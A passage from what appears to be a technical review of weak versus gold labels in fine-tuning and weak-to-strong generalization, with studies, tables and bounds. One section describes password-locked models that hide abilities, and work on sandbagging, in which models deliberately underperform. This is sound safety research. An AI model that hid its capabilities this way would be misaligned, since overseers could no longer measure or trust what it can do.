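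Recent studies apply the horizontal measure outside language. *Pretraining for Sample-Efficient Neural Interfaces* (2026) uses it for decoding recordings from electrodes implanted in the brain. *Large Geometry Models Are Priors For Fast Physics Pretraining* (2026) uses it for predicting the airflow around cars, where each training example is a simulation that takes a lot of computation.

| Task | Target | Examples with the prior | Examples without it | Saved | Multiplier |
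|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 80% accuracy | 50 | 5,000 | 4,950 | 100 |
| Brain recordings | The baseline's score on all its data | about 164 | 3,500 | about 3,340 | 21 |
| Cars, WindsorML dataset | Error of 0.25 | 35 | 137 | 102 | 3.9 |
| Cars, DrivAerML dataset | Error of 0.25 | 200 | 400 | 200 | 2 |
| Cars, DrivAerNet++ dataset | Error of 0.25 | 1,623 | 3,246 | 1,623 | 2 |

On the car datasets, the prior has its largest multiplier where it saves the fewest simulations, so it matters whether a study quotes the multiplier or the number saved. The prior saved between 50% and 74.5% of the training simulations, but between 40% and 59% of the training and validation simulations combined. On the largest dataset, 17 of 30 training runs were still improving when they ended, so longer runs might give a different saving.

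In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tried to start with a model that lacked the concept of zero. They stripped nearly all digits and mathematical symbols from a large body of web text and pretrained a GPT-2-sized model on what remained. They then trained it on 10,000 arithmetic problems in which zero appeared only as the last digit of answers such as 10, and tested it on problems like 3 − 3. The model failed, as did an identical one without the pretraining. But when 64 of the training problems involved the number zero, the pretrained model got over 60% of the test problems right, and with 1,024 it got over 90%.

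To measure how many examples pretraining saved, Zeng and colleagues interpolated along the untrained model's curve to find how many examples the untrained model would have needed to match each accuracy the pretrained model reached. Pretraining on ordinary English reduced the number of examples of zero needed by 48.5% on average over five seeds, with a 95% confidence interval from 41% to 56%. The text still contained number words, and they leave open whether the model drew on a word like "nothing".

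### Models with a known hidden ability

When accuracy rises steeply as labels are added, researchers usually can't check whether the model already had the ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models that they knew had it. They fine-tuned open models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Without the password, a locked model scores about as badly as the weak model. The team then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers, without using the password, and measured how much of the hidden performance came back.

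For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving competition maths problems, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the lost performance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a worked solution is more informative than a choice of letter. A choice among four letters carries at most 2 bits, so a label on one task can be far more informative than a label on another.

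Demonstrations from one branch of maths also unlocked the model's ability in the others, even when each branch had its own password. This is strong evidence of selection, because solutions to algebra problems could hardly have taught the model the rest of maths.

The number of labels a model needs doesn't show whether they elicited knowledge it already had or taught it something new. The locked model needed a few hundred labels to answer exam questions it already had the ability to answer, while 64 examples took the arithmetic model from failure to over 60% accuracy on problems with zero, a number that was almost new to it.

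Elicitation worked less well when the demonstrations were poor. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned password-locked models on answers from Llama 7B, which performed worse than the locked models did with the password but better than they did without it. The locked models became more accurate than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their performance with the password, however many answers they trained on. Because these models were known to be capable of more, the poor demonstrations must have limited their accuracy. On an ordinary weak-label curve, a similar plateau might reflect the limits of the student.

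Good demonstrations did not always restore full performance either. When the task was to explain the mistake in a piece of code, the locked model trained on reference explanations still performed much worse than it did with the password. Training it instead on explanations from the strong model it had learned to imitate closed most of the gap. The style of the reference explanations was probably hard for the locked model to reproduce.

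Another check trained the locked models on answers from the weak model, which they already imitated. These answers contained almost nothing new, yet accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks. In some settings, a few such answers raised accuracy more than many did. Greenblatt and colleagues treat the effect as an artefact, and it was small compared with the gains from good demonstrations. Still, it means that part of an early rise in accuracy can come from disturbing the model's parameters rather than from what the labels contain.

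The results probably make elicitation look easier than it usually is. Training with the password had made the strong answers highly salient, and an ability that a model hides for some other reason may take more labels to bring out. In a small toy task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) similarly warns that models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform, because of goals they developed in training or reasoning about their situation may be harder to unlock than models with a password.

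### When more weak labels make things worse

In theory, accuracy can rise and then fall as weak labels are added, because their systematic errors add up until they outweigh the prior. Two recent analyses find similar declines in trained models, though for different reasons.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a supervisor and a student that are identical linear models. Both predict a number from p features and, like Wu and Sahai's models, fit their training data exactly. The supervisor trains on noisy gold labels, and the student trains on the supervisor's predictions for m new inputs.

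If m is at least p, the student has enough equations to recover the supervisor's weights exactly, so it copies the supervisor, including its errors. With fewer labels, it recovers only part of the weights, mostly along the directions in which the inputs vary most. This partial recovery helps the student when the supervisor's errors lie mostly in the other directions, and hurts when it misses too much of the true signal.

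In one simulation with 400 features and a supervisor trained on 200 gold labels, the student did worse than its supervisor with fewer than about 17 weak labels. With more, it did better, but its advantage shrank towards zero as the number of weak labels approached 400. In another simulation, with noisier gold labels, the student did better than its supervisor with one or two weak labels, worse with between about 3 and 29, and better again after that. A curve with only a few points could easily miss the range where the student does worse.

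At least in a linear model, a student with no pretraining and no more capacity than its supervisor can still beat it. The decline isn't inevitable. Zeinalpour and Najafi also analyse students with more features than their supervisors, and find that when the number of features limits the student more tightly than the number of labels, extra weak labels only help once there are enough of them. For evidence from language models, they cite Busbridge and colleagues (2025), who found that training on more of a weaker model's output eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the student was much more capable.

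*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) describes a decline that happens during training. The inputs contain an easy clue to the right answer, a hard clue, or both. The supervisor, a simple linear network, can use only the easy clue, so it guesses when only the hard one is present. In the simulation, 30% of inputs contain only the hard clue, and the supervisor is right about 85% of the time. The student network can learn both clues. It learns the hard one from inputs that contain both, because the supervisor labels those correctly.

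With 75 weak labels, the student memorised them and did no better than its supervisor. With 2,000, it also fitted the labels, including the wrong ones, but became clearly more accurate than the supervisor. With 20,000, it came close to perfect test accuracy early in training, when its predictions still corrected the wrong labels. As training continued, it began to fit those labels too, and its test accuracy fell. Oh and colleagues prove that the early correction happens in their model, but they observe the later decline without proving it. They suggest that once the student fits the correct labels well, the wrong ones produce most of the remaining loss and so dominate further updates.

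They also tested students on pairs of handwritten digits, some of them dimmed to make them harder to recognise. Average accuracy rose from 84.6% with 500 weak labels to 88.5% with 1,500, then fell to 86.6% with 2,500. The supervisor scored about 86% throughout. This rise and fall matches the predicted shape, but the standard deviation over five runs was 2.9 points at the peak, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

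The two kinds of decline have different remedies. In Zeinalpour and Najafi's linear model, every student trains until it fits its labels exactly, and the remedy is to use fewer labels. In Oh and colleagues' model, the student can keep all 20,000 labels if training stops early. Choosing when to stop normally requires gold validation labels, which count towards the budget.

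## How many weak labels is one gold label worth?

Gold labels used to decide when to stop training cost as much as gold labels in the training set, so a developer with a fixed budget must weigh both uses against buying more weak labels. The exchange rate is the number of weak labels that would raise accuracy as much as one more gold label. If the next gold label would add 0.1 points and the next weak label 0.02, the exchange rate is five, and weak labels are the better purchase only if they cost less than a fifth as much as gold labels.

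A single label changes accuracy too little to measure, so researchers estimate an average rate from the number of gold labels that a whole batch of weak labels can replace. The rate usually changes as labels accumulate, so the average can be far from the rate at a particular number of labels.

### Why the rate changes

If label errors are random, the rate is roughly constant. Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, write the effective size of a mixed training set as

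n_effective = n_gold + λ × n_weak

where λ is the share of a gold label's information that a weak label conveys. One gold label is then worth 1/λ weak ones. For a yes-or-no task with balanced answers and random errors in 20% of the labels, λ is 0.28 and the rate is 3.6, which is the noise factor from the information count.

When there are more than two possible answers, labels can be wrong most of the time and still be useful. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) trained a small network, with no pretraining, on 50,000 images of handwritten digits. Its test error was 1.0% with correct labels, 2.3% when half the labels were wrong at random, and 8.2% when 80% were wrong. Even with 80% wrong, a label is more than twice as likely to be the right digit as any particular wrong one. They calculated that 60,000 of these labels should be worth about 1,148 correct ones, and in practice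 they were worth about 1,000, so one gold label was worth 50 to 60 weak ones. By the same formula, one gold label is worth about 4.5 labels that are wrong half the time.

That experiment is dated, and the exchange rate is different for a pretrained student. If the student is already 99% sure of an answer, a label with a 20% error rate carries only about 15% of a clean label's information, so one clean label is worth about seven weak ones rather than 3.6.

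Systematic errors have a larger effect. Xu and colleagues describe the student's error, when weak labels are plentiful, as

error = α/(n_gold + λ n_weak)^β + δ/(1 + γ n_gold)^ρ + ε

The first term is the error from having too little data, and labels of either type reduce it. The second comes from the supervisor's systematic mistakes, and only gold labels reduce it. The last term, ε, is error that no amount of data removes, and the other Greek letters are constants that depend on the task. While labels are scarce, the first term dominates and weak labels are a decent substitute for gold. As weak labels accumulate, the first term shrinks towards zero, so another weak label changes almost nothing while another gold label still helps. The number of weak labels worth one gold label therefore grows without limit. If adding weak labels starts to increase the error, no number of them is worth a gold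 label.

### Ten weak labels or one gold label

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured this trade-off on language models. They converted seven datasets that Burns and colleagues had used into yes-or-no questions covering reading comprehension, common sense, science and grammar. The supervisor was Qwen-1.5 0.5B and the student was Llama 3 8B. They fine-tuned the student on weak labels, then on a separate set of gold labels, and counted the validation labels for both stages towards the budget.

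A gold label cost $1 and a weak label $0.10. The currency is fictitious, since the labels they have in mind, such as an expert's verdict on whether complex code is secure, would cost far more. For each budget they tried many mixes and reported the best. These are the averages over three of the datasets, on tests where guessing scores 50%:

| Budget | Weak share of labels in the best mix | Accuracy | Accuracy with two solved examples in the prompt |
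|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% | 63% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% | 75% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% | 84% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% | 88% |

The shares are fractions of the number of labels, not of the budget. With a budget of $257, the best mix is roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 gold ones, so about half the money goes to gold labels. With $1,025, only about 4% goes to weak labels.

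Mallen and Belrose divide the budgets into three regimes. In the quantity-dominant regime, up to about $64, the developer can't afford enough labels of any kind for training to converge. Ten mostly correct labels teach the student more than one correct label because it is still learning the basics of the task. In the mixed regime, around $256 to $512, the developer can afford enough weak labels to bring the student close to the best performance they can produce, and the rest of the budget is better spent on gold labels. In the quality-dominant regime, from about $1,024, the developer can afford enough gold labels to train the student nearly to convergence, and weak labels are mostly a waste of money.

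The exchange rate varies widely in their results at other prices. One version of the experiment used Burns and colleagues' confidence objective during the weak stage. In that version, the student reached 69% accuracy on a budget for 650 weak labels but no more than 61% with 257 gold labels, so one gold label was worth fewer than three weak ones. Gold labels were worth much more at higher accuracy. The student reached 81% with 1,025 gold labels, but only 76% on a budget for 25,700 weak labels, even when some of that budget went to gold labels.

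The boundaries between regimes depend on the price of weak labels. At one cent each, the best mix for $1,025 in that version was still 90% weak, and at 50 cents it was all gold. With a better supervisor, Qwen-1.5 4B, the mixed regime was less pronounced because weak labels alone performed better.

There are two reasons to read the table cautiously. Mallen and Belrose picked the best mix after seeing the results, which a developer could not do. They also left out of the budget the 8,000 gold labels per task that they used to train the supervisor. That is reasonable if the supervisor stands in for cheap human labellers, as they intended. But a developer who had 8,000 gold labels would do better to train the student on them, since about half that number already gave 87%.

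### Label quality in the prompt

The last column of the table shows results from fine-tuning the student with two solved examples before each question. This raised accuracy by up to five points with no real downside. The quality of the fine-tuning labels mattered a great deal, but using gold instead of weak labels for the examples in the prompt made little difference.

The prompt result looks like concept selection. Mallen and Belrose suggest that the examples make the task more salient, and an example with a wrong answer can still show what kind of question the model has to answer. The fine-tuning result is harder to interpret, because wrong labels could mislead a student that is learning new facts, or could equally push a student that already has the right concept towards the supervisor's flawed one.

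Prompting alone scored 58% at every budget and was the best method only at the smallest, $5.

Mallen and Belrose also tried to get more from each gold label. After the weak stage, they bought gold labels only for the questions the student was least sure about. At $257, this gave 79% instead of 77%, a small gain given the variation between runs. The method also requires waiting for labellers halfway through training.

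### Larger models

To see whether the regimes persist in larger models, they repeated the experiment on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, with weak labels that were 70% accurate. Training on 256 to 1,024 gold labels brought out most of what Llama 3 70B knew, but did not reliably bring out what Llama 3 8B knew. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial OpenAI model, reached 92% accuracy with ten gold labels, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, so weak labels were not worth buying for it at any budget.

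Ten yes-or-no labels carry at most ten bits, so nearly all of that performance must have come from what the model had already learned. The role of size is less clear. Mallen and Belrose point out that OpenAI's service may include its own optimisations, and that OpenAI had already trained the model to answer questions, which may make its ability on MMLU especially easy to bring out. GPT-4o-mini also answered through its existing output layer, while the Llama models had to learn a new one. Mallen and Belrose call the scaling results weak evidence that larger models need fewer labels and that the mixed regime moves to smaller budgets as models grow.

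### Gold labels in the validation set

Much of the earlier research on weak supervision used labels from hand-written rules, such as keyword lists. Zhu and colleagues tested such labels in 2023 on RoBERTa-base, which is very small by current standards, so their exact counts are out of date.

The eight datasets covered news topics, reviews, question types, relations between words or chemicals, and names in text. The weak-label methods needed gold validation labels to beat the labelling rules by a clear margin. Choosing the training settings with a validation set labelled by the rules worked no better than choosing them at random.

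A pretrained student often becomes more accurate than its weak labels early in training, before it starts to fit their mistakes. A gold validation set identifies the right time to stop, but one labelled by the rules does not, because a student scores highest on it by imitating the rules. Zhu and colleagues saw this early advantage in a model pretrained on about 100 billion words. Models pretrained on one million or ten million words fitted the weak labels faster than the true labels and had difficulty becoming more accurate than the weak labels at any stage.

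Choosing one of 50 saved versions of a model takes at most log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, of information. That small amount is enough to determine whether the student should match the rules or the truth, which can't be determined from the rules' own labels.

Weak-label methods needed only a few gold labels for validation, and the benefit of adding more usually levelled off at around 30 per class. But unless there were very few of them, the same labels were generally more useful for training. With fewer than five per class, COSINE, one of the best weak-label methods, beat direct fine-tuning on the gold labels. Direct fine-tuning generally overtook it at about 10 per class, or 10 to 20 on the relation tasks. On OntoNotes, a dataset for finding names, it overtook COSINE at 400 gold sentences. COSINE used the same 400 for validation and also had 115,000 weakly labelled sentences, so each gold sentence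 used for training was worth at least about 290 weak ones.

The simplest way to combine weak and gold labels, fine-tuning on the weak labels and then on the gold ones, matched or beat the more elaborate methods. With 50 gold labels per class, though, fine-tuning on the weak labels first raised performance by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

Gold labels helped most when about half of them agreed with the weak labels, and performance fell substantially once more than about 70% did. A gold label that confirms a weak one adds little and may reinforce the rules' bias. The number of weak labels that one gold label is worth therefore depends on which examples get gold labels, as well as how many do.

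An older result appears to conflict with the finding that gold labels are necessary. In *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting under Label Noise?*, Ghosh and Lan (2021) took a method that uses a small gold set to learn which training examples to trust, and replaced the gold set with noisy labels and a loss function that limits the influence of wrong ones, such as mean absolute error. On benchmark datasets, this did as well as methods with gold samples. But such a loss function works only for some kinds of error, so the method replaces gold labels with an assumption about the errors. Zhu and colleagues similarly concede that someone who knew the error rate in advance might be able to choose settings without gold labels.

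### Where weak labels still pay

Zhang and colleagues replied in 2025 that Zhu and colleagues' datasets were too easy, and introduced a harder benchmark, BoxWRENCH. It includes the bank queries and product reviews for which it took more than 1,000 gold labels to match the weak labels. Part of the disagreement is about whether to count gold labels in total or per class. The bank queries have 77 classes, so ten gold labels per class is already 770, and a total just above 1,000 would be only about 13 per class. The product reviews have 31 classes, so matching the weak labels took more than 32 gold labels per class, which is a clearer advantage for weak labels.

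Their results on ChemProt, where the task is to classify how a chemical and a protein interact, show the value of weak labels shrinking:

| Gold labels | Accuracy, gold only | Accuracy, weak then gold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.4% | 62.5% |
| 200 | 58.5% | 68.5% |
| 401 | 68.4% | 72.6% |
| 803 | 77.3% | 77.8% |
| 1,607 | 81.6% | 82.0% |

With 200 gold labels, adding the weak labels helped as much as adding another 201 gold labels. The rules covered about four-fifths of the 12,600 training examples, so one gold label was worth roughly 50 weak ones. With 803 gold labels, the same weak labels added half a point, which is within the variation between runs.

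Better rules made the weak labels worth more gold labels. Zhang and colleagues improved the ChemProt rules with advice from a doctoral student in neuroscience, which raised the share of correct labels from 55% to 63%. On F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, the crossover point rose from about 800 gold labels to about 1,600.

Rules can also be reused. Zhang and colleagues machine-translated Chinese and Japanese voice-assistant requests into English, then applied existing English rules. Matching the result took more than 1,000 gold labels in each language.

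Writing the rules also requires some gold labels. Zhang and colleagues studied 250 labelled examples to write their rules for product reviews and 24 to write their rules for unfair contract terms. These are in addition to the validation labels they base the crossover points on. Rules also take expert time, and Zhu and colleagues argue that labelling a modest gold set may be quicker and cheaper.

### When weak labels do harm

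In medical imaging, weak labels can stop helping early. Xu and colleagues used BiomedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images and their captions, to label images for much smaller students. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Weak labels stopped helping at about 100 gold labels on tissue slides, 20 to 50 on skin lesions, and 250 to 500 on chest X-rays. Beyond those points, they lowered the students' AUC by up to 0.10, 0.14 and 0.08 respectively. Using larger students did not help much. On the tissue slides, six students with 8 million to 89 million parameters levelled off within 0.024 AUC of each other when weak labels dominated.

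Xu and colleagues also compared BiomedCLIP's labels with labels that had the same error rate but random errors. On the tissue slides and skin lesions, the labels with random errors gave an AUC about 0.08 to 0.20 higher. On the chest X-rays, BiomedCLIP's labels gave an AUC 0.03 to 0.04 higher. Its labels there mostly separated normal from abnormal images, and that distinction carried some information about many diseases. Two sets of weak labels with the same accuracy can therefore be worth quite different numbers of gold labels, and which set is better depends on the task.

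The average for a dataset can hide even larger differences. For individual findings on the X-rays, the crossover ranged from 50 gold labels to more than 5,000. For the category "No Finding", BiomedCLIP's AUC was 0.284, so it tended to rank healthy patients below sick ones. Such labels are useful if reversed, but you need gold labels to discover that they are backwards.

Xu and colleagues propose that developers train a student on the gold labels alone, compare it with the weak labeller on the same 10 to 50 gold validation labels, and add the weak labels only if the labeller scores higher. This rule correctly predicted whether weak labels would help in 39 of 42 cases, including all 30 in which the effect was statistically significant.

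### Keeping only some of the weak labels

A developer can also try to raise the value of weak labels by discarding the bad ones. In November 2025, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) proposed using weak labels only on questions the student cannot already answer. The student is trained to estimate the probability that it can answer a question correctly. If the estimate is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions.

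The method improved on ordinary weak-label training by about 2.5 points on each of three datasets when Qwen-1.8B supervised Qwen-14B. On SciQ, a set of science questions, accuracy rose from 88.1% to 90.6%, compared with 93.4% with gold labels. The student needs gold labels from another task to learn what it knows, and here they came from ARC, a dataset of science exam questions.

Those gold labels may explain much of the gain. In one control, a student trained on the same ARC labels but using every weak label reached 90.0% on SciQ. Letting the student choose between its own answers and the weak labels, without the adjustment for similar questions, then added about 0.3 to 0.9 points across the three datasets. The estimates of a student trained on ARC also transferred unevenly, with an AUC of 0.89 on SciQ but 0.48 on grade-school maths problems, slightly worse than guessing.

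*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) uses a small neural network, the trust function, to estimate the probability that each weak label is right. Its input is the supervisor's internal activations, the numbers the supervisor computes on the way to an answer. The student trains only on the labels with the highest estimates.

OLMo2-13B averaged 73.8% on five sets of multiple-choice questions with no training and 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels from OLMo2-1B. It averaged 80.9% when the weak labels were filtered to keep only the most trusted, and 81.2% with the same number of gold labels. Filtering therefore increased the weak labels' gain from 0.9 points to 7.1 points. Across eight pairs of supervisor and student, results with filtered weak labels did not differ statistically significantly from results with gold labels in five, and were significantly better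 in one.

At face value, one trusted weak label was worth about one gold label. But the trust function had learned from about 100,000 gold labels in MMLU's training data, while the students trained on at most 2,000 labels per dataset. The comparisons do not include a student trained directly on those 100,000 labels, the test Zhu and colleagues would ask for. There may also be a more direct leak, because MMLU's training data includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA, two of the sources for the five test sets. The trust function separated right from wrong labels almost perfectly on questions from those two sources, but its AUC with the Qwen supervisor was only 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on SocialIQA.

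The chess experiments avoid that overlap by using separate puzzles. Qwen3-14B solved 44.1% of test puzzles after training on trusted weak labels and 39.9% after training on the same number of gold ones. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the trusted puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with gold labels, it solved 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles, not the labels. OLMo2-13B did worse with trusted labels, solving 41.5% compared with 54.5% for gold.

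A trust function needs fewer gold labels if a rougher filter is good enough. On chess, its AUC was 0.76 with 100 gold labels, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. But a trust function doesn't transfer to a different type of task. One trained on chess had an AUC of 0.56 on multiple-choice questions.

The gold labels behind these results are easy to overlook because they often serve some purpose other than training the student:

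| Work | What the gold labels were for | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Mallen and Belrose | Training the supervisor | 8,000 per task |
| Zhu and colleagues | Choosing training settings | Little benefit beyond about 30 per class |
| Zhang and colleagues | Writing the rules | 24 for contract terms, 250 for product reviews |
| Xu and colleagues | Deciding whether to add weak labels | 10 to 50 |
| Lang and colleagues | Teaching the student what it knows | Labelled questions from ARC |
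| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | Training the trust function | About 100,000 for multiple-choice questions |

Even a perfect measure of a supervisor's accuracy would not determine how many of its labels are worth one gold label, because students differ in which errors they pick up. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for students that are linear in their labels. Such a student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two different worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A developer choosing among several supervisors therefore needs some gold labels to find out which errors the student will inherit. In Li and Cai's analysis, the number of gold labels needed depends on how many comparisons between supervisors remain unresolved, not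 on the size of the student's representation.

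## What can neither the prior nor unlabelled data supply?

Some information about a task can come only from labels, however good the model's prior is. The simplest example is which name goes with which group. Suppose a model has sorted maths solutions into two groups, one containing exactly the correct solutions. Labels must still supply 1 bit to identify which group the user wants the model to call "correct".

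One gold label provides that bit. Weak labels that are right 80% of the time can also provide it, through a majority vote. If the supervisor marks a solution from group A "correct", that is a vote for A being the correct group, and so is marking a solution from group B "incorrect". If the errors are independent, the vote turns out like this:

| Labels | Chance of naming the groups wrongly | Average accuracy | Average accuracy with gold labels but overlapping groups |
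|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 68% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 94.2% | 76.5% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 98.8% | 79.3% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 79.9% |

When the groups don't overlap, a student scores 100% if it labels them correctly and 0% if it swaps the labels, so no single run scores 94.2%.

Systematic errors do no more harm here than random errors at the same rate. If the supervisor is wrong about every long solution, and 20% of the solutions are long, then 80% of the votes on randomly drawn solutions are still right. The model can't adopt the supervisor's own concept, because it is choosing only between the correct concept and its opposite. If the model had instead sorted the solutions into four groups, by correctness and length, a separate vote on each group would mislabel both groups of long solutions, and no number of weak labels would fix that.

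Castelli and Cover studied the naming problem in 1995 and 1996 for groups that overlap. In their setting, every input comes from one of two probability distributions, and its label correctly names the distribution. They assume that a learner with unlimited unlabelled inputs could work out both distributions. It would still have to guess which name belongs to which distribution, so without labels it would be right half the time. As labels arrive, its error rate approaches the lowest possible rate exponentially fast, which is typically much faster than in ordinary classification.

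The last column of the table illustrates Castelli and Cover's setting. The best possible rule is right on 80% of inputs, because the other 20% look more like members of the wrong group. Each gold label therefore supports the right naming of the groups 80% of the time, and 11 of them bring the student within a percentage point of the best possible accuracy. In their 1996 paper, Castelli and Cover conclude that labelled examples are exponentially more valuable than unlabelled ones when the learner knows the two distributions but not their names or how common each is.

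### Concepts that fit the unlabelled data

Balcan and Blum (2009), in *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning*, point out that such assumptions leave only one natural way to divide the inputs. A real collection of documents can be divided in many natural ways, such as by topic, tone or author, and a model that groups the documents without labels may use the wrong one.

Their own model starts from a list of concepts and a measure of how compatible each concept is with the unlabelled data. For example, a web page can be described by the words on it or by the words in links that point to it. A concept is then a pair of rules, one for each description, and its incompatibility is the share of pages on which the two rules disagree. The learner can estimate this share without labels.

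Suppose the right concept is on the list and perfectly compatible, the examples are random, and the labels contain no errors. Balcan and Blum prove that it is then enough to have

m = (1/ε)(ln K + ln(2/δ))

labels for an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. This resembles the Occam bound, but K counts only the concepts whose incompatibility is at most ε. With a list of 1,024 concepts and the same tolerances as before (10% and 5%), about 106 unlabelled examples are enough to rule out the rest. The learner then needs about 106 labels if all 1,024 concepts are compatible, 51 if four are, and 44 if two are.

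Even 44 is far more than the one gold label needed to name the two groups, which was enough because the correct concept and its opposite disagree on every input. If the remaining concepts are far apart, far fewer than 44 labels can be enough. Balcan and Blum show that, for linear rules and two descriptions that are independent given the label, one gold label and enough unlabelled examples can achieve any desired error rate.

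The savings shrink when the right concept is only roughly compatible. If its incompatibility is t, K has to include every concept with incompatibility up to t + 2ε, which is 25% when t is 5% and ε is 10%. If 200 of the 1,024 concepts qualify, the bound is 90 labels. Estimating compatibility accurately enough takes about 2,260 unlabelled examples.

If the notion of compatibility is wrong, unlabelled data can do harm by ranking the right concept below many wrong ones. Balcan and Blum guard against this by interleaving this ranking with one fixed in advance. At worst, the right concept ends up twice as far down the combined list as in whichever ranking placed it higher. That adds 1 bit, which requires about seven more labels at a 10% error rate.

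Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) are more pessimistic, concluding that unlabelled data cannot improve guarantees on the number of labels needed without very strong assumptions about how the labels are distributed. In *The Information-Theoretic Value of Unlabeled Data in Semi-Supervised Learning*, the learner knows the distribution of inputs exactly, which is the most that unlabelled data could provide. If the inputs are strings of n bits and the label is always the value of one particular bit, this knowledge can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor that grows as log n. If the labels could follow any function of the input, it doesn't reduce the number at all. The newcomer picking mushrooms is in the second situation, since knowing how common each species is doesn't help them tell which ones are poisonous.

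These limits apply to unlabelled inputs, but pretraining text contains much more than inputs. A model trained on field guides has, in effect, already been trained on labels for many species. Its prior acts as one of the strong assumptions Ben-David and colleagues discuss, and it reduces the need for labels only where it is correct.

### Two worlds with the same weak labels

Li and Cai show that unlabelled data also cannot determine how much weight a developer should give to each of several supervisors.

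Their students are linear in their labels, which means that a student trained on a mixture of two supervisors' labels predicts the same mixture of what it would have predicted after training on each supervisor alone. One example is a student that keeps its pretrained features fixed and learns only a linear output layer with squared loss. With unlimited weak labels, the simplest student of this type learns the part of the labels that its features can express and none of the rest. In average squared error,

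supervisor's error = expressible part + inexpressible part

student's error = expressible part + A

where A is the error of the same student trained on gold labels. The student beats its supervisor if the inexpressible part of the supervisor's error is larger than A.

Li and Cai's main example has three independent features, u, z and v, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The student can use u and z but not v. The first supervisor's label is 2u + z + v and the second's is −2u + z − v, so students trained on them predict 2u + z and −2u + z. The right answer is u/2 + v in the "plus" world and −(u/2 + v) in the "minus" world. The inputs, weak labels and trained students are identical in both worlds.

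In the plus world, supervisor 1 misses the right answer by 1.5u + z, so its average squared error is 1.5² + 1² = 3.25. Its student cannot express v, which adds another 1. The other errors follow in the same way:

| | Plus world | Minus world |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
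| Student of an equal mixture | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Student of the best mixture | 2 | 2 |
| Student trained on gold labels | 1 | 1 |

In the plus world, a student trained on supervisor 1's labels does worse than the labels themselves, so a developer should use the labels directly. In the minus world, training a student on them reduces the error by 3. The best mixture gives supervisor 1 a weight of 5/8 in the plus world and 3/8 in the minus world.

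Without gold labels, no procedure can distinguish the two worlds, however many unlabelled inputs it has. Any procedure for deciding whether training on supervisor 1's labels would help will be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds. Any procedure for choosing the weights will have an expected error at least 0.25 above the best possible in one of the worlds, and equal weights achieve this bound.

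This is another case of the naming problem. Each correct answer in one world has the opposite sign in the other, and none is zero, so one noiseless gold label is enough to identify the world. A prior could do this only by favouring one world in advance.

Knowing which supervisor is more accurate would also be enough here, but it isn't always. In another of Li and Cai's examples, each supervisor fits the truth as well as its single feature allows, and both have an error of 5 in both worlds. The student of supervisor 1 has an error of about 4.8 in one world and 7.5 in the other, and these errors are reversed for the student of supervisor 2.

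### How many gold labels fill the gap

The missing information can be very small. If s is a student's prediction and f is the right answer, the student's average squared error is

average of s² − 2 × average of (s × f) + average of f²

When a developer compares two students, the f² term cancels, and the developer can calculate the s² terms without labels. The only unknown is the average of f times the difference between the two predictions. In the example, that difference is 4u, and the unknown average is +2 in the plus world and −2 in the minus world. The developer can estimate this average by multiplying each gold label by the difference between the students' predictions and averaging the products.

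With k supervisors, there are at most k − 1 such unknowns. Li and Cai prove that weights chosen with n gold labels have an expected excess error of at most

(k − 1)V/n

where V is an upper limit on the mean squared gold label for any input. If gold labels are +1 or −1, then V is 1, and choosing weights for eight supervisors to within 0.05 of the best possible error takes at most 140 gold labels. In the worst case, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

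To decide whether training a student on a supervisor's labels beats using those labels directly, we need different information, about the part of the labels that the student cannot express. In one simulation, it took 175 gold labels to get two unrelated decisions both right 90% of the time, and 749 to get 256 unrelated decisions all right that often. When the decisions were all duplicates, it took about 100 to 110 gold labels, regardless of the number of decisions.

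Unlabelled data can reduce the number of unknowns if the developer makes further assumptions. Disagreements between supervisors show how their errors differ, but not any error they all share. Many methods for combining weak labels therefore assume that each supervisor's label is a multiple of the truth plus an error unrelated to the other supervisors' errors. Li and Cai show that the assumption needs to be slightly different: each supervisor's error must be uncorrelated with the predictions of the other supervisors' students. With at least three supervisors, unlabelled data then determine everything relevant to the weights except one multiplier, and the bound for eight supervisors falls from 140 gold labels to 20. The multiplier can be negative, so the developer needs labels to determine even its sign. Checking the assumption also requires labels.

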